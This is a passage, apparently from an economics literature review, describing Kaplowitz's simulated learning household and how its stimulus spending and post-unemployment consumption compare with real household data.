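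Data on individuals are more informative. Rawat describes a study by Kaplowitz (2025) of a simulated household that starts with the optimal savings plan and keeps updating it from experience over 50 quarters. In real data, unemployed households that previously had few assets spent about 50% of a stimulus payment, and those that had more assets spent about 34%. The simulated households showed a roughly similar gap. They also spent less for a long time after a spell of unemployment, as real households do. Rational households that face borrowing limits can't produce both patterns together. Kaplowitz's explanation relies on the errors a household makes while it is still learning, whereas Brusatin and colleagues and Gabriele and colleagues study agents after training has removed most of those errors. Nobody has yet tested Kaplowitz's household in a full economy, where its spending would change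 the prices and wages it learns from.
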